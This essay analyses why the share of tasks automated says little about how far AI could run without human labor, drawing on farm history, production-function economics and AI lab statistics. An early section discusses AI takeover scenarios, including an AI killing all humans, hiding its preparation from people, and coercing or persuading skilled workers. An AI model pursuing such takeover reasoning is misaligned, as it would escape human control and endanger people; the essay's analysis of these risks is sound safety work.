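# Why the share of tasks automated is a poor measure of AI's independence from human labor

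## What it means for AI to need human labor

An industry's automation share is the fraction of its tasks that machines do. Its dependence on people is the fraction of its output that would be lost if people stopped working. Dependence can't be inferred from automation share, so an industry with 90 percent of its tasks automated is not necessarily about 10 percent dependent on people. Farming illustrates why, and the same problem arises in judging how close artificial intelligence (AI) is to running without human labor.

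In 1820 an American farmer spent fifty to sixty hours growing an acre of wheat with a walking plow, a sickle and a flail. By 1930 a farmer with a tractor and a combine needed three or four hours to produce the same twenty bushels. These figures come from Olmstead's chapter *Agriculture* in the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, which also shows farming's share of the workforce falling from 72 percent in 1820 to 2.4 percent in 2000. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2023 while labor input fell by 76 percent, so each unit of output took roughly a twelfth as much labor. Better seed and chemicals explain part of the change, but machines now do most of the physical work.

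Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, argued in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in 2026 that if nobody could do any farm work tomorrow, output would fall by 100 percent despite modern machinery, just as it would have in the year 1000. She guesses that if farmers kept working but gave up their machines, yields would drop by well over 90 percent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because modern farmers and modern machines each produce very little without the other.

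Even the most automated farms still use human labor. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes Quint Pottinger, a Kentucky farmer who planted 2,000 acres with a driverless tractor. Pottinger wakes the tractor's computer with a text message at about 5:30 a.m., checks the cameras, and starts the tractor by 6. It then plants until around midnight. At harvest, a person still drives the combine. *Autonomous vehicles for farming* (2017) describes an earlier British project that automated more of the work on a much smaller plot. A team from Harper Adams University and the company Precision Decisions grew spring barley without anyone entering the field to work it, and harvested 4.5 tonnes against a predicted 5. But an agronomist used drone images and samples to decide what to spray, where to spray it and when to harvest.

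### Why an AI might need people

The question of whether AI needs human labor comes largely from arguments about AI takeover. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a well-known scenario in which a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, pointed out that an AI that did this under conditions like today's would probably destroy itself too. Its electricity comes from a grid that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Each step depends on a few key firms scattered across the world, and much of the know-how is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

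An AI might work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts answers that it would then be risking its future on skills it had never tested, and that testing them first would reveal its plans, since people can spot an AI practicing chip manufacture more easily than they can spot a hidden motive. The AI could also coerce or persuade the people with the skills, but it would have to win over all of them, in many countries. One reader objected that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overstates the obstacles.

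The point about testing looks like the weakest part of the argument. An AI wouldn't need to practice in secret if chipmakers and power companies were paying it to learn the work, and Cotra expects them to do so as soon as it is capable enough. The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals that surviving would help it achieve. AI Impacts concedes that an AI might destroy itself along with people.

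An AI that is trying to survive has a reason not to kill everyone while it depends on their labor, but that dependence gives people much less protection against losing control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in charge while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

### Tasks, substitutes and complements

A task is a unit of work that production needs and that either a person or a machine might do, such as sowing a field or replacing a failed part in a power plant. Two tasks are substitutes if more of one can readily make up for less of the other, and complements if it mostly can't. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one task rises 1 percent relative to another, producers use about σ percent less of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, they use the two tasks in fixed proportions regardless of price.

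Take a farm with two tasks, sowing (S) and harvesting (H), where one unit of each yields one unit of grain. A standard formula for output is

Y = (½S^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose σ is 0.5. If machines make sowing a hundred times as plentiful and harvesting stays the same, output doesn't quite double. If harvesting stops, output falls to zero however much sowing is done, and a task with this property is called essential. In this formula, every task is essential when σ is 1 or less.

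If the formula is applied to two ways of controlling weeds, spraying and hoeing, with σ at 2, neither task is essential. With no hoeing, one unit of spraying still gives a quarter of the usual weed control, and four units give all of it.

A second kind of substitution is easy to confuse with this one, namely a machine taking a person's place within a single task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter on the economics of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all economically valuable work), keeps the two apart. Restrepo writes the amount of any kind of work as

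X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labor, Q is computing power, and α is the computing power it takes to replicate one unit of human work. If machines can't do the work at any price, α is infinite. The plus sign means that within a task, once α is finite, a machine can replace a person completely. Total output then depends on all the X's together, and there the tasks may well be complements. So machines can be perfect substitutes for people in ninety-nine tasks out of a hundred, and everything they produce can still hang on the person doing the hundredth.

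### Self-sufficient AI and the steps toward it

At the far end of the scale is an AI system that needs no people. Coinlive reported an early version of this idea from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who proposed calling an AI "general" if, given robot bodies, it could carry on civilization by itself after all humans had disappeared. His test considers only capability, whereas the standard in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay for Planned Obsolescence, depends on what people have actually built. The essay defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely." The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. All of this, from mines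 and power plants to data centers and research, can be called the AI production stack.

Suppose AI systems become able to run power plants through robots, but people still run them because nobody has installed the robots. These systems might pass Buterin's test, which concerns what they could do if they had bodies. They might well fail Cotra's, because after the last human died they would have to build and deploy the robots before the grid stopped working, though Cotra allows that they might find a clever way to manage this. She considers it a merit of the definition that it depends on deployment, partly because she expects the companies in the stack to automate themselves quickly once they can.

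To keep running indefinitely without human labor, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. To multiply, they might first shrink their models to fit more copies on the same chips, but that has a limit. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and construct buildings and power stations, finding new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short.

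Cotra calls this a late milestone and has suggested weaker ones. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, she describes an AI population that survives with the help of some unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Such a system would still need people, but no longer their expertise. Lee thinks something like it could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though with far more workers than Cotra has in mind.

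For a single industry, Cotra marks three thresholds on the way from total dependence to none.

*Adequacy* is the first point at which there would still be some output with all the people removed. A farm would reach it by bringing in any harvest, however poor, with nobody sowing, making decisions or doing repairs. The British barley project would have reached it on one hectare if software had replaced the agronomist. In AI research, Cotra guessed in 2026 that teams of AI agents left to themselves would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field slowly over some years. People may not notice when AI reaches this threshold, because no company would hand its research to systems that could only just manage it.

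*Parity* comes when removing the AI systems would slow an industry more than removing the people. An AI company would be past parity if shutting off its models slowed its progress more than dismissing its researchers would. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where a leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress. She now places that point somewhat beyond parity. Since no loss can exceed 100 percent, parity can't come before adequacy. If Cotra's guesses about farming are right, the loss from removing machines is within ten percentage points of the loss from removing people, yet farming has not reached adequacy.

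*Supremacy* is the point at which removing the people would raise output. AI has already reached this point in chess. A human working with a chess program can draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but the human contributes nothing and costs money.

### Putting a number on dependence

The removal test is the question of what would still come out of a system, and for how long, if people stopped working. Its result fits in one formula:

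D = 1 − (output without people ÷ output with people).

D is the share of an industry's output that would be lost if its human workers were removed, so it is 1 if all production would stop and 0 if nothing would change. The industry reaches adequacy when D first drops below 1 and supremacy when D drops below 0. Parity requires D to be smaller than the share of output that would be lost if the machines were removed instead.

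The formula needs a stated period. Suppose Pottinger's tractor can work a full day without help once it has started. If Pottinger disappears at five past six in the morning, the tractor still does the day's planting, so D for that day is about 0. But nobody sends the message to start it the next morning. Over thirty days of planting, the farm gets one day's work done, so D is about 0.97. If the output being measured is harvested grain, D is 1, because nobody drives the combine.

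AI hardware follows the same pattern over a longer period. Suppose the power stayed on and every chip failed after exactly six years, which is within the range AI Impacts gives. Without people to make new chips, D would be 0 over the first six years, 40 percent over ten years and 94 percent over a century. The true figures would be higher, because the grid needs constant attention. For any system that is only using up its stock of working parts, D climbs toward 1 as the period gets longer. Self-sufficient AI in Cotra's sense can't follow that pattern, because its copies keep multiplying.

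D also depends on how much output has to be maintained. Suppose that out of a thousand equal-sized data centers, ten have their own power supply and robots able to maintain them for a year. D for that year is 99 percent if the goal is to keep all thousand running, but 0 if the goal is to keep ten running. A company selling AI services would care about the first figure. Someone worried about human extinction should care more about the second, and about whether those ten could build an eleventh, since a small remnant that can grow is enough for AI to continue without humans.

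D also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people who leave. Restrepo remarks that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse." This is a closing remark in a theoretical chapter, with no estimate to support it, but it could be true if each half of the workforce does some essential tasks that the other half can't take over. Losing either half would then stop the whole economy.

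### Using people and needing them

A person doing a task is weak evidence that the task requires a person, because firms use whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. In Restrepo's notation, a firm will hire someone as long as the wage for a unit of work is below the price of the α units of computing power that would replace it. Even if machines can do everything, he argues, it may be better to leave some tasks to people and use the computing power elsewhere. He expects people to keep some of what he calls supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which can stay fixed in quantity while the economy keeps growing. Machines would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, though people might do some of it too. Such an economy might still employ many people, but its growth would not depend on them.

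American farms once employed workers they turned out not to need. Until the end of 1964, the bracero program recruited Mexican guest workers for US farms. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by how exposed they were to the program's end and could not detect any effect on farm wages or employment. Farmers switched to methods that took less labor and changed their mix of crops. NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a summary of the research, likewise reports that employers adopted labor-saving technology rather than raising domestic wages or hiring more domestic workers. A count of tasks in 1964 would have classed the braceros' jobs as human work, even though farms could reorganize to do without much of it.

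This is only a partial removal test, though, because farmers, mechanics and machine makers were still there to reorganize the work. Removing everyone would also remove the people who would have arranged the replacement. Suppose a warehouse pays someone $20 an hour to carry boxes that a robot could carry for $60. If the robots are already in a storeroom and other machines can start them, losing the worker raises costs but barely reduces output. If nobody has built the robots yet, the boxes don't move until machines build the robots. The share of tasks automated is the same in both cases, because the worker does the same job.

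Lee expects this sort of arrangement to spread. For most factory tasks, he says, a humanoid robot makes little sense when a simpler and sturdier machine can do 90 percent of the job and a person can set the box of parts down next to it. He foresees firms automating 95 to 99 percent of a job, hiring people for the rest and scaling up the combination. On his view, an economy where people stay essential for a long time would have a very high automation share. Cotra treats the spread of automation through the AI production stack as a sign of progress toward self-sufficiency. If her forecasts are right, robots should take over more of the stack's tasks within a few years, and if they don't, she will conclude that progress is slower than she forecast. She also expects an ambiguous period when a few people still work in parts of the stack and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

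During that period the automation share would be very high, and people might naturally conclude that AI was about to stop needing human labor. The question is whether a high share supports that conclusion.

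## What an automation share counts

"90 percent automated" can mean several things, depending on how someone calculated the share. An accounting firm might mean that software does 18 of the 20 duties on its list. It might also mean that software does the work that once took up 90 percent of staff hours, or 90 percent of the wage bill, or that software produces 90 percent of the pages in its reports. A consultant might use the same figure for a firm where people still do nearly everything, meaning only that software could do 90 percent of the work.

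### Ten tasks, nine of them automated

Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, and each costs $100 in wages. Machines then take over nine of the tasks for $5 each. A person still does the tenth for $100, so the total cost falls from $1,000 to $145.

| How the share is measured | Calculation | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Cost before automation | $900 of $1,000 | 90% |
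| Cost now | $45 of $145 | 31% |
| Number of tasks, with the tenth split into five | 9 of 14 | 64% |
| Number of tasks, with the nine merged into three | 3 of 4 | 75% |

Choosing between the old costs and the current ones is a version of what economists call an index-number problem, which arises whenever one figure has to summarize many items whose relative importance changes. A measure of inflation can weight each good by what households bought in some past year (a Laspeyres index) or by what they buy now (a Paasche index). The two usually differ because households switch away from goods that have become expensive. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. In the ten-task example, the old weights show how much of the work people once did has gone to machines, and the current weights show how much of today's spending goes on work that machines do. Statisticians sometimes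 take the geometric mean of two such figures, as the economist Irving Fisher recommended for price indexes. Here that gives 53 percent, but it is hard to say what that figure would measure.

Current weights can also make the automated share fall when the machines improve. If the cost of each machine task drops to $1, the share falls from 31 percent to 8 percent ($9 of $109), although the machines still do the same nine tasks. Old weights don't have this problem, but they leave out work that didn't exist in the base year. If the nine machines need a new kind of technician to maintain them, the share by old cost is still 90 percent.

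If the tenth task is essential, all output stops without the person who does it, and D is 1. If the task is a decorative finish that buyers would happily do without, D could be close to 0. The costs and the number of tasks are the same in both cases, so neither 90 percent nor 31 percent is an estimate of dependence.

The last two rows of the table come from listing the same work differently. Cost weights solve part of this problem, because five small tasks that together cost $100 count for as much as one large task that costs $100. They help less when a machine does part of a task. On a farm where a person drives the combine, someone might list harvesting as a single task and mark it as human work. Someone else might list cutting, threshing, cleaning and steering, and find that the machine does three of the four. To weight those by cost, they would need a separate cost for each, but a combine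 has only one price.

### Tasks that AI could do

Much of the research on AI and jobs uses exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Many of these scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides about 900 occupations into roughly 18,000 tasks. Researchers rate the tasks, or the abilities they require, and combine the ratings into a score for each occupation.

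Definitions of exposure vary widely. In a study by Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts as exposed if a system like GPT-4 could let a worker do it in half the time, and an occupation's exposure is the share of its listed tasks that pass this test. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, gives their headline results as 80 percent of the US workforce affected in some way and 19 percent with at least half of their work affected. But a worker who uses a chatbot to do every task twice as fast is still doing every task, so an occupation could be 100 percent exposed by this definition with none of its tasks automated.

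The result also depends on whether a study counts occupations or tasks. According to a review of studies up to 2023 by the research group Epoch AI, Frey and Osborne had AI researchers judge whole occupations and concluded that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation. Arntz and colleagues looked at the separate tasks within jobs and put the high-risk share at 9 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The difference in countries may explain part of the gap, but several other teams that switched from occupations to tasks also found much lower figures.

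Epoch AI also compared the scores that different methods give the same occupations. Among the methods designed for AI, the scores from the two that agreed best explained only 8 percent of the variation in each other, and the rest were uncorrelated. One reason is that the methods use very different evidence: Webb matched the wording of AI patents to the wording of job tasks, while Felten and colleagues linked AI's scores on benchmark tests to the abilities each job needs. Schaal, using a later version of the Felten scores than Epoch AI did, reports a correlation of 0.31 between these two methods, which is still weak.

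More recent scores agree better with one another. Schaal had language models rate about 19,000 tasks on features that might make them easy or hard to automate in the long run, such as how much digital data exists about them and how much unwritten know-how they take. Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, so each set explains about half of the variation in the other. Schaal's scores do not correlate positively with scores from before large language models. Some of the agreement between the two recent studies may come from the raters, since both used language models to rate tasks from the same database, but the human raters in the Eloundou study largely agreed with GPT-4.

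The treatment of physical work is a bigger problem than the disagreement when judging whether AI could run without people. Eloundou and colleagues class physical skills as unexposed by definition, while Webb's patent method puts power plant operators among the more automatable occupations. The two give opposite impressions of how close AI is to running its own electricity supply, and neither involves checking what would happen at a power plant if the operators left.

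Researchers who agree on which tasks are exposed must still decide how much each one counts. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) weight tasks by how often workers say they do them. They find that tasks exposed to software built on language models account for about 42 percent of employment but 52 percent of the wage bill. The unexposed tasks, which are disproportionately manual or involve dealing with people, make up about 45 percent of labor but only 34 percent of its cost. Weighting tasks by wages therefore makes the work that AI can't yet do seem smaller because it pays less, even though low-paid work can be essential.

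Frequency is also an imperfect measure of time. Bouquet and Sheffi convert an answer of "daily" into 260 repetitions a year and "hourly or more" into 2,080, then treat every repetition as equally long because O\*NET doesn't record how long tasks take. On that basis, a surgeon who operates about twice a week and glances at charts every hour would seem to spend less than 5 percent of the year operating. They acknowledge that the method may underweight rare, lengthy tasks, and they test other assumptions about duration. Its main advantage is that it doesn't count all of a job's tasks equally. The median occupation has 19 tasks, but on average the top three take up about 31 percent of the labor.

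### Tasks that AI does

Firms don't adopt AI for everything it can do. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared exposure scores with AI use at work, as reported in a representative survey of German employees. Exposure alone explained 14 percent of the variation in AI use between occupations. The paper's own index, which also accounts for what AI costs to use and how productive workers are relative to their pay, explained almost 60 percent. It differed substantially from the exposure scores for about 30 percent of workers. This fits Restrepo's account, in which whether a person or a machine does a task depends on cost.

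The 60 percent may somewhat overstate how well the new index performs, because Lindenlaub and colleagues estimated the cost of using AI for each task partly from where people had already adopted it. The weak result for exposure doesn't have that problem, but it seems to conflict with a finding that Schaal cites from Tomlinson and colleagues, whose data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot showed correlations above 0.7 with the Eloundou scores. The two results may be compatible, because chatbot records show only what people do once they have opened the chatbot, whereas a survey of employees also includes those who never open it.

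The share of workers who report using AI doesn't measure automation either. Everyone in an office could use AI daily and still be responsible for the same tasks as before.

### A language model's history of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated the share of tasks automated in each decade to find out how much of past economic growth came from automation. They considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but instead used OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model that searches for sources and writes reports.

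The model listed essential tasks for each sector. Jones and Tonetti describe lists of 150 tasks, though the sample instructions they publish, for the car industry, are for 100. Each task had to be something a person could do in principle, and had to exist both in 1950 and today. Their examples include "tire attachment" and "windshield installation." The model then rated how automated each task was at ten-year intervals from 1957 to 2017, using figures such as 10 or 35 percent for partial automation. "Automated" meant done without human involvement, a much stricter standard than halving the time. The automation share is the unweighted average of these ratings.

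By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950. In recent years the figure has been around 50 percent in retail and more than 85 percent in computers and electronics.

Jones and Tonetti argue that equal weights are correct for their purposes, because their economic model already includes a task's importance in the productivity of whoever or whatever does it. That settles how to weight the tasks, but the boundaries between them still came from the language model. Its published instructions for the car industry were to take into account the fraction of farms that have automated each task, presumably a leftover from the version for agriculture.

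Some of the results are sensitive to these details. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half the language model's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

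Jones and Tonetti's method covers physical work, unlike most measures of AI exposure, but it leaves out newer kinds of work because it requires every task to date back to 1950. They mention repairing computers and entering data into spreadsheets as tasks that didn't always exist, and they treat new technology as a new way of doing old tasks. That simplification is reasonable in a model of long-run growth, but it is a serious gap when judging dependence on human labor, because some of the newest tasks involve looking after the machines that took over the old ones. A farm's list would include planting but might not include restarting a driverless tractor's computer, even though Pottinger's planting depends on it.

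### Tasks that people hand to AI

AI companies can measure automation more directly, since they have records of what their own staff delegate to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on a computer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period.

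The success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. Suppose a team has a hundred tasks of this length and hands over forty. A 46 percent success rate means the agents finish about eighteen of the hundred. If the researchers learn which tasks agents handle well and hand over only those, the success rate will rise even if the agents are no better. The rate could also fall while the agents improve, if growing trust leads researchers to delegate harder work. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned.

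The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). A team that delegated equal numbers of each would see a success rate of 52 percent. If it switched to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68 percent with no change in what the agents could do.

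OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the two reports aren't strictly comparable.

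The September report also sorts the agents' output by type of research work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People still set research priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A decision that researchers never hand over can't lower the agents' success rate, even if the agents would make it badly.

Other figures from the same company show how much the result can depend on the choice of denominator. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, so agents accounted for about 76 percent of the total working time. This counts eight hours of an agent running the same as eight hours of a person working, whatever either gets done. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's agent system, produced 99.8 percent of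 employees' output tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. But that is a share of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT, so human work isn't counted. The figure measures which OpenAI product the staff were using and would be the same if they did nearly all their work by hand.

OpenAI also asked its researchers a hypothetical question that comes closer to the removal test. The median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep its most advanced coding agents. Researchers may be poor judges of this, but if they are right, losing the agents would hurt at least as much as losing 40 percent of the people. Losing all the people could still be far worse, in which case AI research at OpenAI has not reached parity.

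The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, addresses one weakness of OpenAI's success rates, because the people using the agents don't choose the tasks. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both another of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

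The rise is strong evidence that AI can now do many substantial pieces of computer work from start to finish. But even a share of 100 percent would leave out a lot of work, because the projects can all be done remotely and somebody had already defined each one well enough to hire a stranger for it. If an agent succeeds on 41 projects in a hundred, the client also has to find out which 41, and if a person has to do that, even the successful projects involve some human work.

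### AI's share of code

The best-known automation figures from AI companies are for computer code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude writes 90 percent of Anthropic's code. A Chinese account of Anthropic's stock market filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of contributions to the codebase in September.

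These are shares of output, and output can grow without people doing less. According to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose people wrote all the code in 2024, and each engineer still writes as much by hand. At 45 times the old output, AI's share would be 44/45, or 98 percent, without AI having taken over any of the code engineers used to write. Engineers have probably cut back on writing code themselves, but the share doesn't measure by how much.

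The companies also count different things. Google's figure is for new code that its engineers have approved, so a person was still involved with each line, if only briefly. EconoTimes contrasts it with a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. Assistance would not count as automation under Jones and Tonetti's definition. Measuring code by volume gives a thousand routine lines a thousand times the weight of one line that fixes a serious fault.

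Writing code may no longer be what limits these companies. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) quotes Fiona Fung, who manages two of Anthropic's product teams, as saying "Coding is no longer the bottleneck." If she is right, automating more of the coding would add little, and the code share leaves out the tasks that do hold up the work.

Hiring has also continued alongside the agents. Between January and September, work on safety and alignment at OpenAI, measured in workweeks, rose by 77 percent. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to new hires, along with staff moving from other areas and the aftermath of a security incident in July. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company still describes humans as central to AI development.

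The share of code written by AI also leaves out the physical work in the rest of the AI production stack. Even if AI wrote all of a company's code, its data centers would stop running just as soon if people stopped doing that physical work.

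## Why the remaining human tasks can take a growing share of cost

In the ten-task example, the person doing the tenth task was paid $100 throughout, but that $100 grew from 10 percent of the product's cost to 69 percent, and then to 92 percent once the machines became cheaper.

Labor's total share of cost fell, though, from 100 percent when people did all ten tasks to 69 percent now that they do only one. Automating a task takes income away from workers, but as machines get cheaper, the tasks that people still do make up more of the remaining cost. Whether labor's share rises or falls depends on which happens faster.

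When some activities improve in productivity more slowly than others, their share of total cost can grow. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) tries to explain why city services, universities and theaters kept getting more expensive. It divides the economy into activities where output per hour of work keeps rising and activities where it rises only occasionally. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting the hours. But a half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labor, and the audience would object to using less.

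The model has two sectors with outputs

Y₁ = aL₁ and Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt),

where L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers, a and b are constants, and r is the rate at which productivity grows in the second sector. Wages in the two sectors go up and down together, because workers can change jobs. Dividing the wage by output per worker gives the cost of one unit of each product, and the ratio of the two costs is

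C₁/C₂ = (b/a)e^(rt).

If r is 2 percent a year, the price of a concert, measured in air conditioners, rises about sevenfold in a century.

The concert's share of total spending depends on how buyers respond to its higher price. If they cut back in proportion, the share stays the same and concerts become increasingly rare relative to air conditioners. If they keep buying the same number of concerts per air conditioner, workers have to keep moving into music. Suppose each sector starts with half the workforce. After a century of 2 percent annual productivity growth in making air conditioners, 88 percent of workers are in music, which therefore accounts for 88 percent of all costs. The economy's growth rate has dropped from 1 percent a year to about a quarter of a percent.

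A task that machines can't do won't necessarily take a growing share of cost, because buyers may give it up unless it is essential. Baumol gave examples of both outcomes. Families kept paying for college as fees rose, so higher education took a growing share of their income. But large stately houses, which need a lot of work to run, had nearly disappeared by the time he wrote, and handmade pottery had become a luxury.

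Baumol's model has no machines and counts only labor costs, so labor's share of cost is always 100 percent and only its division between the sectors changes. Baumol also believed that an activity's technology places it in the group with slow productivity growth, and he put retailing there. But Jones and Tonetti report that retail productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) grew 1.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, the same as in car manufacturing. An activity can therefore leave the slow group, which matters to whether people will always be needed for certain tasks.

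### Adding machines to the argument

Aghion, Jones and Jones extended Baumol's idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Their formula is the same kind as the one for sowing and harvesting, but with very many equally important tasks instead of two. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest. One unit of capital, K, does one unit of an automated task, and one unit of labor, L, does one unit of a remaining task.

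If firms spread each input evenly, every automated task gets K/β units of capital and every remaining task gets L/(1−β) units of labor. Leaving out general technical progress, output is

Y = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

The tasks are complements, so σ is below 1 and ρ is negative.

In a competitive market, a unit of capital or labor earns what one more unit would add to output. Multiplying those earnings by the amount of each input and dividing by total output gives

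capital's share = β^(1−ρ) × (K/Y)^ρ

labor's share = (1−β)^(1−ρ) × (L/Y)^ρ.

Dividing one by the other removes Y:

capital's share ÷ labor's share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ.

Automating more tasks raises β, which raises capital's share, but adding more machines per worker raises K/L, which lowers capital's share because ρ is negative. The extra machines increase the output of automated tasks, but buyers have little use for more of it without more output from the human tasks, so its price falls proportionally more than its quantity rises.

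When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. If machines do 90 percent of the tasks, the ratio is then 81 divided by K/L. In the table, L is 1.

| Machines per worker (K/L) | Output | Labor's income | Capital's income | Labor's share | Output without labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0 |
| 81 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| 729 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 90% | 0 |

The automation share is 90 percent throughout the table. From the top row to the bottom, the number of machines grows 81-fold, but their total income is no higher. Output can never exceed 100, however many machines there are. In every row, output would be zero without people, because machines in the model cannot do the last tenth of the tasks.

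The top row, where there are nine machines per worker and a machine earns as much as a worker, is also a limit. Aghion and colleagues point out that automating a task raises output only if each automated task already gets more capital than each remaining task gets labor. With fewer than nine machines per worker, firms would do better to give some tasks back to people. So in this model people's share of income is never smaller than their share of tasks, and it can be much larger.

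Suppose that, starting from the middle row, machines take over half of the remaining tasks, so that β rises from 90 to 95 percent. Labor's share drops from 50 to 18 percent. To bring it back to 50 percent, the number of machines per worker would have to rise to about four and a half times its previous level. For any given growth in machines per worker, labor's share holds steady at only one rate of automation. At β = 90 percent, if machines per worker grow 2 percent a year, that rate is about 0.9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If machines take over tasks faster than that, labor's share falls.

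Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which people do every task at the start and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share of tasks, β, therefore approaches 100 percent without reaching it. Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at around one third, so labor still receives about two thirds of income when people do almost none of the tasks.

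The formula for capital's share helps explain this. As β approaches 1, capital's share approaches (K/Y)^ρ, so it depends only on the ratio of the capital stock to yearly output. With a constant rate of investment, that ratio stabilizes. If σ were 0.5, a capital stock worth three years of output would give capital a one-third share.

The simulation shows that near-complete automation is compatible with a high labor share, but not that this outcome is likely. Aghion and colleagues chose the path of automation and say that economists don't know enough to derive it. They also left out improvements in the machines, which would tend to raise labor's share further. In another of their simulations, automation comes in thirty-year bursts with pauses between them. Capital's share tends to rise during the bursts and fall back during the pauses, when machines improve but take over no new tasks.

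### The United States since 1950

Jones and Tonetti compare the automation shares they obtained from a language model with official figures for income in US private business. Charles Jones of Stanford is an author of both papers, so the data are not an independent check on the theory.

| Year | Tasks automated | Tasks left to people | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | 65% |
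| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 67% |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 67% |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 58% |

People lost almost three quarters of their tasks, but labor's share fell by about a tenth. In the first 25 years, labor's share rose slightly even as machines took over a third of the remaining tasks.

The tasks that people still did in 2023 accounted for 58 percent of income that year, up from about 18 percent in 1950 if they were typical of human work then. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labor costs first, which would make the 1950 share even lower.

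In 2017, workers received about 54 percent of income in computers and electronics, where machines did more than 85 percent of the tasks, and 74 percent in retail, where machines did about half. The two industries differed much less in labor's share of income than in the share of tasks automated.

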